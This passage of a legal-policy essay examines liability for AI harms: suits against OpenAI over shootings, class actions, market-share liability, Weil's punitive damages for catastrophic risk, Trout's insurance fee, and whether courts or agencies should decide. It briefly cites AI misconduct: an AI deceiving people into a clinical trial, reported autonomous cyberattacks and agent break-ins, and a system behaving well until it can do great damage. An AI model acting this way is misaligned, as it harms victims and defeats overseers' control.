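Cases in which a user attacks someone else are harder. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responded that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from a third person. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim.

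British Columbia is testing how far such a duty goes. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge that February. It mainly alleges that OpenAI failed to warn police about the shooter's ChatGPT activity (Blake (2026), in *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). The province has a better argument than the Florida plaintiff that the company knew enough to act, since OpenAI has said it banned the shooter's account in 2025 and considered telling the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complains that OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

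A government brought this suit, but it is about one attack, one user and one alleged omission, so a court can handle it much as it would a private claim. The province may still struggle to recover some kinds of expense. In *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), a California appeal court refused to make protesters at a nuclear plant repay the cost of policing them, because no statute allowed such recovery.

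The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles the product question by counting software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how European reforms and proposals are meant to help injured people who cannot see inside an AI system, partly by presuming a defect unless the developer disproves it. The EU never adopted a companion directive on AI liability.

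### Jobs, information and security

Many effects of AI are more diffuse than a death or a shooting. A harm can be diffuse because each person loses little, nobody can be sure what caused the loss, many people or companies contributed to it, or the loss is neither money nor physical injury. Few harms have all four features, and each causes a different legal problem.

| Feature | Lost jobs | Polluted information | Weakened security |
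|---|---|---|---|
| Small individual stakes | No, a worker may lose a year's pay | Yes, each fake article wastes a few minutes | Usually, though a hospital may spend millions |
| Uncertain cause | Often, since a recession can look the same | Yes, readers rarely know who wrote it | Partly, since investigators can trace some break-ins |
| Many contributors | Developers, employers and their competitors | Thousands of users, several models, social media sites | Developers, attackers, sellers of faulty software |
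| Intangible loss | No | Mostly | Partly, since much of it is the risk of a future attack |

A worker replaced by software can lose a lot of money, and a court could easily measure the loss, but the worker would struggle to show that anyone is liable for it. American employers can generally dismiss people because a machine is cheaper, and the machine's developer has no duty to keep those people employed. Negligence law also tends to exclude purely economic losses. After a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months, nearby businesses sued over lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence because they had not suffered personal injury or property damage. If displaced workers deserve compensation, a legislature will have to provide it.

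Claims over polluted information are weak on every count. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, wants liability to be the centre of AI governance, but he concedes that misinformation and election interference are unlikely to support a claim. Claims over weakened security fall in between. An organisation can sue if an AI agent breaks into its systems, but other organisations that buy better security in case they are next have a weaker claim, because the harm they are guarding against may never reach them.

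### A false terrorist alert

The leading federal case on intangible harm began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer's credit check, supplied by TransUnion, flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

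In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could get damages for the credit bureau's false alerts. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses, while the alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. The majority reasoned that an intangible harm is concrete if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised, such as defamation, the disclosure of private information or intrusion into someone's private life. Congress cannot make a harm concrete just by letting people sue over it. A risk of future harm may justify an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, but it does not by itself justify damages.

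Some AI claims pass this test easily. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over fake sexual images of them, a harm that resembles old wrongs against privacy and reputation. In Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, the plaintiffs allege that outside contractors read conversations without users' consent. A user whose chat somebody read can make a good comparison to intrusion, but one whose chat was available to reviewers and never opened looks more like the 6,332 class members.

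The same goes for a Hugging Face user whose access token an AI agent could have taken in July but did not use. Living among less reliable information also does not resemble any traditional wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, pointed out that people turned away from federal court could still bring such claims in state courts.

### Twenty dollars from ten million people

Suppose an AI shopping agent has a flaw that makes it overpay, and ten million users lose $20 each, or $200 million in total. Nobody will sue alone, since filing in a California small claims court costs $30, more than the loss.

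**A class action** lets one user sue for all ten million. A judge has to find that the questions they share outweigh the individual ones, which is likely here because the same flaw caused every loss. Suppose the company settles for half of the harm, $100 million, and the lawyers and administrators take $30 million. If the company can credit everyone's account, each user gets $7. If users have to send in a form, most will not. In a 2019 study of consumer class actions, the Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9%. At that rate, 900,000 people would claim their $20, or $18 million in total. The settlement terms would determine whether the other $52 million went to larger payments, to charity or back to the company.

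The company may also be able to prevent the class action through a contract that requires customers to arbitrate individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that such a contract could bind a couple who complained about a $30 charge on phones advertised as free. Few people will arbitrate over such a small sum. These terms do not bind people who never agreed to them, so a class action is more useful to people hurt by someone else's AI than to the company's own customers.

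**An attorney general** can sue without a class, and a customer's promise to arbitrate does not bind the state. California has about 12% of the country's population, so its attorney general could seek about $24 million for 1.2 million residents. The state can also ask for a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, or $3 billion if the judge counted each resident once. A judge probably would not award that much, but the company would have to take the case seriously. The amount it paid would depend on the attorney general's budget and priorities and on the judge's discretion, not on the $200 million. Users in other states would need their own attorneys general to act.

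**A tax** requires no proof about any particular victim. If agents make four billion purchases a year and overpay by $200 million in total, a charge of five cents per purchase makes the industry bear the cost. But a flat charge gives no company a reason to fix its flaw, since a careful developer pays the same five cents. A charge based on each company's measured errors would give companies that reason, but it would require regular audits. Only a legislature can impose a tax, and the ten million users get nothing unless the legislature also sets up a fund for them.

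Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that taxes suit climate change better than AI. He reasons that anyone can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but not trace a particular flood to it. A particular AI accident is often traceable, but nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds. The shopping agent is an exception because its harm is frequent and easy to count.

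### When nobody knows which company did it

Now suppose that agents built by five developers took the $20 from strangers' bank accounts, and no investigator can tell which agents took money from which account. Ordinarily every plaintiff would lose, because none could show who had harmed them.

The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother took to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, with each paying in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it had not made those pills. In the bank account example, a developer with 40% of the market would owe $80 million. If developers with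 30% of the market were abroad and beyond the court's jurisdiction, the victims would lose that $60 million, because California later held that each company pays only its own share.

Sindell's approach worked because every company sold the same drug, DES, so market share was a fair measure of the danger each had created. AI models differ, and the most popular may be the safest. New York's highest court refused in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) to divide liability for shootings among gunmakers by market share, partly because guns are not interchangeable and the makers' sales practices differed. Illinois rejected the approach even for DES. A judge applying it to AI would also have to decide whether to measure market share by users, revenue or the number of agents running. AI developers can make it easier to identify which model caused a harm by keeping logs, and a court could reasonably hold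 it against a company that chose not to.

Public nuisance claims can help governments when each person's loss is too small to sue over or each company's share of the harm is uncertain, because the claim concerns a condition affecting the whole community. Ten California cities and counties brought such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint. A trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint from homes, an appeal court reduced the order, and in 2019 they settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of lawful products.

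The lead paint case also depended on having something to clean up. A judge could order AI developers to pay for repairing hospital computers that their agents had damaged. It is harder to say what a fund for repairing public knowledge would pay for, and an order to remove false statements would face First Amendment objections.

### Charging for disasters in advance

None of these methods works for catastrophic risk, because nobody could collect damages afterwards. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting beforehand, by adding punitive damages to the awards in smaller accidents.

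Weil starts from the premise that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of powerful AI while strangers bear most of the risk. He argues that developers would take the right amount of care if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. But they will never pay for the worst harm, because an award is worthless if nobody survives, the courts have stopped working, or the company goes bankrupt. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. That covers 1,000 deaths at the $10 million that American agencies assign to a life. The economist Steven Shavell had already made the general point, when comparing liability with regulation, that the threat of a lawsuit deters less when the defendant could not pay.

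Weil also wants strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. He explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that under present law a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, and that not building the system does not count. Courts already impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

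Weil's worked example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into joining it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil would divert part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

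The size of the award should also depend on whether the precautions that would have prevented the accident would have reduced the risk of the catastrophe. If not, there is little point in punishing the company for failing to take them.

#### No warning accident

Weil admits that the scheme collects nothing if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents before it. This could happen if a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, or if companies learned to prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the larger danger.

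Punitive damages can make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe only if smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits are frequent enough. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p*, its cost is *H*, and the chance of such a smaller accident is *q*, the punitive award has to be *pH/q* for the developer to expect to pay *pH*. In Weil's example *pH* is $2 billion, which is the right award only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the award would have to be $20 billion, twice the $10 billion at which Weil says current insurance policies tend to top out.

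The events of 2026 partly support his side. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that developers were investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control. If that is even roughly right, accidents short of catastrophe are common. People still disagree about whether these accidents resemble the way a catastrophe would start.

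#### A company that cannot pay

A start-up facing a $2 billion award would go bankrupt, and its founders, knowing this, might ignore the risk. The largest developers have more to lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-offering documents as showing $131 billion on hand. That would cover the $2 billion award many times over, or about 13,000 deaths at $10 million each, but it would not cover a million deaths.

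For everyone else, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead. This would bring in a cautious outsider before any accident, which also helps with the problem of missing warnings.

Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. According to Econofact, insurers want these exclusions because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear very large losses. If insurers continue to exclude this damage, a rule requiring coverage for it would work as a ban.

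Anthropic has given a similar warning about itself, which the nonprofits suing in San Francisco have described fairly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company also doubted insurers' expertise.

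The warning is good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but not good evidence of how likely it is. Companies selling shares list even unlikely risks, because investors can sue over a risk they left out. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to the public, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for people who aren't investors.

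#### Juries guessing probabilities

Weil's $2 billion depends on the jury's figure of 0.2%. A jury that estimated 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that estimated 2% would award $20 billion. Experts disagree by at least that much. Weil replies that regulators have to guess too, and they do so before the failure, while a jury has seen how the system failed. He also thinks individual juries can be wrong as long as juries are right on average, since companies respond to what they expect to pay.

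That reply works only if judges leave high awards alone as well as low ones. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times the $10 million in the clinical trial example is $90 million, less than 5% of the risk the award is meant to reflect. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also forbids juries to punish a defendant for harm to people who are not in the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more.

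Most states also require malice or recklessness before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil believes state judges have the power to change this, but he would rather have legislatures do it, because companies need to know the rule before the first accident. Under his plan, juries would put a dollar amount on catastrophic risk only after elected officials had told them to.

#### A fee instead of a verdict

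In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that rare and unpredictable verdicts would show developers clearly what to change, and suspects that some would spend money on better lawyers instead of safer systems. Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disaster and charge them a fee for each large training run. Officials would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, they would pay respondents whose answers were more common than the group had predicted. Part of the fee revenue would go to safety research.

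Under a 1957 US law, nuclear plant operators carry a fixed amount of insurance, and the law caps what they owe beyond it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends capping liability for frontier AI developers too, so that insurers can afford to cover them. Weil objects that a cap removes the worst outcomes from a developer's calculations. Weil also argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

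Trout's fee would partly meet that objection, because it would rise with the estimated risk, whereas the old nuclear fees depended only on a plant's power output. Developers would also have to pay it even if their systems had never had an accident, which is not possible with Weil's punitive damages. But a legislature would have to create the fee, officials would have to run it, and developers would have a reason to understate the danger in the survey. Trout suggests making independent experts a large majority of those surveyed, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

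## Comparing courts, legislatures and agencies as decision-makers

Gabriel Weil would let juries estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Trout would have officials estimate it by surveying experts. Both methods would often give wrong answers, so the choice is between two flawed institutions. Legal scholars have compared courts with other decision-makers for more than half a century. Their theories provide the best argument for keeping judges out of decisions about frontier AI, and several replies to it.

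### Problems whose parts pull on each other

The best-known account of what courts cannot do is *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller starts from how people take part in a decision. Voters cast ballots and traders bargain, but the parties to a lawsuit present evidence and reasoned arguments to a judge. A task is therefore unsuitable for a court if the people it affects cannot usefully argue about it.

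Fuller's example is the will of a wealthy woman named Timken, who left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying who should get which. If the Gallery got the Renoir, it might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so a judge could not decide about one painting without affecting the claims to all the others. Neither museum could argue that it had a right to the Renoir in particular. Fuller called such problems polycentric, or many-centred, and compared them to a spider web. Pulling one strand spreads tension through all of it, and pulling twice as hard creates a new pattern of tension instead of doubling the old one.

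He also imagined courts setting every price in an economy. They would be too slow and, more importantly, a judge could not know whom to hear before knowing the answer, because a three-cent rise in the price of aluminium would affect different people from a five-cent rise. A judge choosing the size above which to ban AI models would have the same problem, because each possible limit would affect different developers and customers.

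Fuller saw only two good ways to solve such problems. Someone in charge can decide, as a manager does, or the people concerned can bargain. The museums bargained, and one of their lawyers told the judge that they were good friends and would work it out.

Almost every case has some polycentric element, though, and Fuller thought a case was unsuitable for courts only when that element dominates. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are similar, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and the blasting could kill more people than the crossings would. The judge may never hear about this because the lawsuit concerns one crossing. An order keeping one capable AI model off the market could go wrong in the same way if hospitals and software companies needed that model to find flaws in their own systems.

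### Comparing institutions as they are

Even if a court would handle a problem badly, other institutions might do no better. In *Imperfect Alternatives*, the American law professor Neil Komesar compares the market, the political process and the courts, and finds all of them complex and imperfect. He objects to comparing a realistic picture of one institution with an ideal picture of another. Shaffer (2017), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, summarizes Komesar's claim that every institution is biased by who takes part in it.

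People take part in a decision when the likely gain is worth the time and money. A few companies with a lot at stake will therefore usually have more influence on a legislature than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Sometimes an angry majority instead overrides the interests of a small group. Courts are harder to lobby, but suing is expensive and there are few judges.

Komesar applies this to *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), where neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sued over its dust. New York's highest court refused to close the plant, which employed more than 300 people, and made it pay the neighbours $185,000 in permanent damages. The judges said solving air pollution was a job for government. On Komesar's approach, they should also have asked whether the government would hear from the thousands of other people breathing a little of the dust.

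### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful, letting victims sue after an accident and having an agency set safety rules before one. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four questions:

1. Do companies or officials know more about the risk?
2. Could a company pay for all the harm it might cause?
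3. Might it escape being sued?
4. Which system costs less to run?

When companies know more than regulators, liability has the advantage of letting each company choose its own precautions. Liability is also cheap to run when accidents are rare, because the costs of a lawsuit arise only after someone is hurt. Regulation is better when a company could not pay for the harm it caused, or when victims would never trace the harm to it.

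Liability gives a company too little reason to take care when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose *x* to minimise *x + p(x)h*, which is also the best choice for society. A company with assets *A* smaller than *h* can lose only *A*, so it will minimise *x + p(x)A* instead. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and a $500 million precaution would lower the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by $1 billion but the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not buy it.

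Shavell (2008) also notes in *Liability for Accidents* that under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, so the law gives it no reason to do less of a risky activity. For example, judges usually ask how carefully somebody drove, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Shavell lists research and development among the activities that courts would struggle to include in a negligence standard. Negligence law is therefore much better suited to judging how OpenAI tests its models than how many new models it should train.

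Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be handled mainly through liability and that serious hazards to health or the environment need regulation. But in his *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and liability is too weak.

Economists disagree about whether complying with regulation should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistaken verdicts make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful innovation. They would set safety standards in advance and, in some situations, exempt companies that meet them from all liability. Their argument applies when an activity benefits society more than the company doing it. Weil, who argues for strict liability, assumes that AI development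 benefits the company more than society. Whether AI developers deserve such protection depends largely on whether he is right.

### Judges who doubt themselves

In *Judging Under Uncertainty*, Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that because judges have limited information and competence, they should defer to agencies when a statute is unclear and to legislatures when the Constitution is unclear. He sets aside the long debate over which methods of interpretation the Constitution requires (Siegel 2007) and asks what judges can do well.

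In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), Vermeule considers decisions where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. An agency may have good reason to make a choice but no good reason to prefer any particular option, and then even flipping a coin can be rational. For example, an AI regulator would have to decide which models to inspect, and might have no better argument for a threshold of 10^26 training operations than for twice that. Vermeule thinks judges should accept the agency's choice in such cases, though they can check that it put enough effort into gathering information.

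*From First-Best to Least-Worst* (Goradia, 2025) applies the same doubts to officials. Administrators have biases and motives of their own, which the structure of the executive branch can make worse, so independent review by judges may be the least bad arrangement. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon knows far more than any judge about military software, but Judge Lin found that the administration had used one of its designations to punish the company for its opinions.

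Vermeule's advice also assumes there is a decision to defer to. He writes about judges interpreting statutes and constitutions, while the main suits against AI developers rely partly on nuisance and negligence. If there is no agency to defer to, a judge who declines to decide leaves the decision with the developer. Vermeule could reply that inventing new duties for AI developers is the kind of ambitious judging he warns against. That would be a good reply to a suit demanding a halt, but a weak one to a claim that a company let its AI agents break into somebody's computers.

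### Suing to make somebody else act

A lawsuit can also put pressure on other institutions. Ewing and Kysar (2011), in *Prods and Pleas*, observe that the American system divides power so that each branch can stop the others from doing too much, and they think the branches should also push one another when they do too little. A prod makes it hard for another institution to keep avoiding a problem. Their example is the 2007 ruling that the EPA had to give scientific reasons for not regulating greenhouse gases, which was awkward for an agency that relies on its scientific reputation. A plea is only a request for help, as when the Supreme Court repeatedly told Congress that the mass of asbestos lawsuits called for national legislation.

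Ewing and Kysar think most nuisance suits over the climate would probably fail on the merits, but they want judges to reach the merits instead of dismissing the suits for lack of standing or as political questions. A judge who explains why nuisance law cannot help the victims of a real harm shows the legislature a gap that only legislation can fill.

Zasloff's *Courts in the Age of Dysfunction* goes further, arguing that courts should use their legal powers to improve policy when politics fails instead of worrying about their competence. Legal Planet's *Prods and Pleas/Stopgaps and Failsafes* accepts much of the theory but argues that courts prod the other branches more through administrative and constitutional law than through suits for damages. The record supports that criticism. The 2007 ruling came from a challenge to an agency, and the German legislature tightened its climate targets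 within months of losing a constitutional case. Asbestos suits, by contrast, never led Congress to pass a general compensation scheme for victims, and a bill to create a $140 billion fund failed in the Senate in 2006.

Lawsuits can also prompt legislators to protect the defendants. American cities began suing gunmakers in the late 1990s, and in 2005 Congress passed a law protecting the industry from most such suits. AI plaintiffs face a similar risk, since draft bills in Congress would override some state laws. A loss on the merits is also harder to recover from than a dismissal for lack of standing.

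### The argument for leaving frontier AI to others

These theories can be combined into an argument that judges should stay out of disputes over how dangerous a frontier model may be:

1. The answer depends on technical forecasts.
2. Other institutions can make those forecasts better than judges can.
3. The trade-offs are polycentric, so a lawsuit cannot take proper account of them.
4. Voters must be able to remove whoever makes such an important choice.
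5. Courts should therefore leave the choice to elected officials and the agencies they create.

Some AI disputes do not depend on forecasts. California's attorney general, for example, wants to know what OpenAI knew about its agents before the July break-in. Courts also often make forecasts, as in merger cases, where a judge has to predict whether the merged company would harm competition.

However, the judge in a merger case can look at what happened after similar mergers. Bliss points out that nobody can do that for human extinction, because by definition we have no experience of it. The first premise is therefore true of catastrophic risk, but the lack of experience is a problem for experts too. Bliss cites a survey suggesting that around half of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 5% or more, which means around half put it lower. Deferring to experts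 does not settle much when they disagree about whether the danger is serious.

### Who has the facts

The Supreme Court supported the second premise in the power plant case, saying that an expert agency is better equipped than a judge to set emission limits. For frontier AI, though, the companies hold much of the important knowledge. For instance, an expert agency could not have acted on what OpenAI's staff saw the company's agents doing in late May unless it had a way to learn of it.

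Courts are good at getting facts because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and sworn testimony. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco companies, which settled in 1998, brought out millions of pages of internal records. An AI case could reveal test results, warnings from staff and logs of earlier incidents. Judges can also appoint their own experts to explain the material.

Disclosure in a lawsuit usually starts only after the defendant has lost its motion to dismiss, and a judge may keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details from the public. It also reveals only what the company knew. If nobody there understands how its next model will behave, a court order can't produce a document that explains it. An agency with power to test models before release would do better here, because it could create new evidence.

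### Judges and connected problems

Halting frontier development is a polycentric problem because the amount of work that moves to rivals depends on how long the halt lasts and who else it covers, and the effect on China's developers would depend on all three. A judge choosing between a six-month and a two-year halt would be in the same position as Fuller's judge setting the price of aluminium.

But courts manage some highly connected problems. In a bankruptcy, paying one creditor more leaves less for the others, and changing one payment can undo the agreement on the rest. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 with more than $600 billion in assets, a bankruptcy court in New York supervised the distribution to creditors.

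Bankruptcy does not quite refute Fuller, because the judge seldom works out the plan. The company and its creditors negotiate one, the creditors vote on it in groups, and the judge checks it against detailed rules that Congress wrote. A group accepts the plan if more than half of its voting creditors approve it and they hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to the voters. The judge supervises a bargain, and bargaining is one of the two methods Fuller thought could work.

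An AI case could copy part of the bankruptcy process. A judge could press the developers and the plaintiffs to negotiate a testing plan, then check that they kept to it. But bankruptcy brings in everybody with a claim, while these negotiations could leave out many of the people exposed to a catastrophic AI risk, including foreigners, children and people not yet born. Five companies and four nonprofits could reach an agreement that suited them but few others.

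The third premise also barely applies to narrower orders. Requiring OpenAI to monitor its own agents during tests would hardly affect other companies. Preston describes climate change as polycentric, yet he finds that judges have become more willing to hear climate claims. The Australian courts he discusses are more likely to review a decision that directly affects one person's rights than a broad policy that affects people indirectly. By that standard, a court is well suited to decide a hacked company's claim against the developer but poorly suited to limit the size of all future models.

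### Voters and absent decision-makers

Federal judges serve for life, so the fourth premise counts heavily against them. But most of the big suits of 2026 are in state courts, and trial judges in California and Florida stand for election every six years. Agency officials and the executives who now decide which models to train do not. If accountability to voters is what matters, leaving the choice to the companies is the worst option.

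The argument also assumes that elected officials or an agency will actually decide, though its supporters rarely say so. Bliss interviewed lawyers who try to interest lawmakers in extinction risks, and one described the usual response as "we've got so many crocodiles closer to the boat". In a 2023 poll that Bliss cites, 46% of American adult citizens were somewhat or very concerned that AI would end the human race. Komesar's theory explains how this much concern can produce little law. Voters who worry about AI also worry about many other things, while a handful of developers follow AI bills closely.

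A legislature can reasonably decide to do nothing, and a judge should respect inaction more when lawmakers have debated a proposal and voted it down than when they never took it up. California's governor vetoed a bill on dangerous AI models in 2024, which is some evidence of a choice not to act. Dozens of AI bills are pending in Congress, but that is not evidence of such a choice.

An agency would not necessarily make good decisions either. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the federal agency that policed offshore drilling also collected billions of dollars a year in revenue from it. The government split up the agency after the disaster. An AI regulator would probably hire many of its experts from the companies it supervised, and some would later return to those companies, which could make the regulator reluctant to offend the industry.

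Once these premises are tested, the argument still gives a judge good reason not to order a total halt or invent a limit on model size, but much less reason to refuse compensation, disclosure or an order to obey an existing law.

### Months for a model, years for a lawsuit

Fuller's objection that courts are too slow to set prices is stronger for AI, because developers release new frontier models every few months. Boulder's suit against the oil companies began in April 2018 and has not gone to trial. A developer releasing a major model every four months would have released 26 in that time, and the model named in the complaint would probably no longer be in use.

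Agencies can be just as slow. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA about greenhouse gases from cars in 1999, and the agency found that the gases were dangerous only ten years later, after losing in the Supreme Court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that new workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. California's legislature was faster, passing its law on frontier AI a year after the governor vetoed an earlier bill.

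Officials who already have the power they need decide fastest, as when the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Courts can also move quickly when they review a single written decision. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Judge Lin ruled in August. But Florida's request for a temporary order against OpenAI raises new legal and technical questions, and the court had still not ruled seven weeks after the state filed it.

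An order about conduct would also last longer than an order about a particular product. An order forbidding OpenAI to test hacking agents without monitoring them would apply equally to later models, unlike an order against GPT-5.6 Sol. Legislation about conduct lasts longer for the same reason, so lawmakers often write the general duty into a statute and let an agency update the details.

### A model that helps novices build weapons

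Suppose a company wants to release a new model even though its own tests show that the model would help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Shavell and Komesar can give different answers about who should decide whether to allow the release.

| Shavell's question | Answer for this model | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The company knows the model, while the government knows more about weapons and the people who want them | Neither |
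| Could the company pay? | No, since a million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion | Regulation |
| Might it escape being sued? | Yes, because investigators may never learn which model the attacker used | Regulation |
| Which system costs less to run? | Courts would act only after an attack, but a regulator would have to test every model | Liability, slightly |

The last answer hardly affects the result. If a regulator tested 30 models a year at $5 million each, the $150 million would be worth spending if the testing lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion epidemic by at least about 1 in 67,000. Shavell's factors therefore clearly favour a regulator that decides before release, with liability as a supplement. A court order after release also could not get the copies back if the company had let anyone download the model.

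Komesar would ask who would show up at the regulator's hearings. Suppose the release would raise each American's chance of dying by one in a million. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of about $10 per person, or $3.4 billion across 340 million people. Suppose also that an early release would earn the company $1 billion. The country would be better off without the release, but no one would hire a lobbyist to avoid a $10 loss, while the company could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still gain $980 million.

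By this measure the regulator looks less reliable than Shavell's factors suggest. A court might do better if a state attorney general or a nonprofit could sue, because the company cannot lobby a judge in private. But no private person would sue over $10 either, and few judges know much about viruses. The market would do worst, since customers pay for what a model does for them, not for its effect on strangers.

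The two theories differ mainly over how the small number of developers affects regulation. On Shavell's theory it makes regulation cheap, since officials have few companies to inspect, while on Komesar's it makes regulation vulnerable to industry influence, because a few large companies can easily organise and their regulator will get to know them well.

Komesar's worry is probably weaker than usual in this case. Military and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep biological weapons away from novices, so the company would have powerful opponents inside the government. After a frightening incident, the public might even push officials into banning harmless models. The worry would be much stronger if the model's main effect were to put people out of work or fill the internet with false information, because no equally powerful agency would oppose its release. In both situations, a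 law that let outsiders challenge a careless review in court would combine the regulator's knowledge with a check on its independence.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Like climate change, AI is a danger to everyone that legislatures have been slow to address, but the two differ in ways that matter to a court. Ewing and Kysar describe two kinds of unlimited harm, one with too many sources to control and one with effects that are hard to predict and may be catastrophic. Climate change is both kinds, but frontier AI is mainly the second.

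AI is easier for a court to handle than climate change because only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas Ewing and Kysar counted nearly seven billion emitters of greenhouse gases. A plaintiff can therefore sue much of the AI industry at once, and can sometimes use logs to identify the company whose system caused an incident. This advantage may not last. Older capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper and more companies publish models for anyone to download, so eventually anyone with enough computers could be the source of the danger.

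The lack of an agreed measure of AI risk is a harder problem for courts. The Peruvian farmer who sued RWE could ask it to pay in proportion to its emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, but it can be a very misleading measure of risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and contains it carefully, while another uses 10^26 and takes no precautions. Dividing liability by computing power would make the careful company pay 80% of the damages, although the careless one may have created most of the danger. A court could compare the companies' precautions instead, but it would then have to judge each company's conduct without a simple number to rely on.

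Climate change also does visible damage before the worst happens. Massachusetts and Kivalina were already losing land to the sea when they sued. Each flood and heatwave lets scientists test their estimates again and gives judges another case. AI may provide similar warnings, and the July break-in may have been one, but a catastrophe could also come without any.

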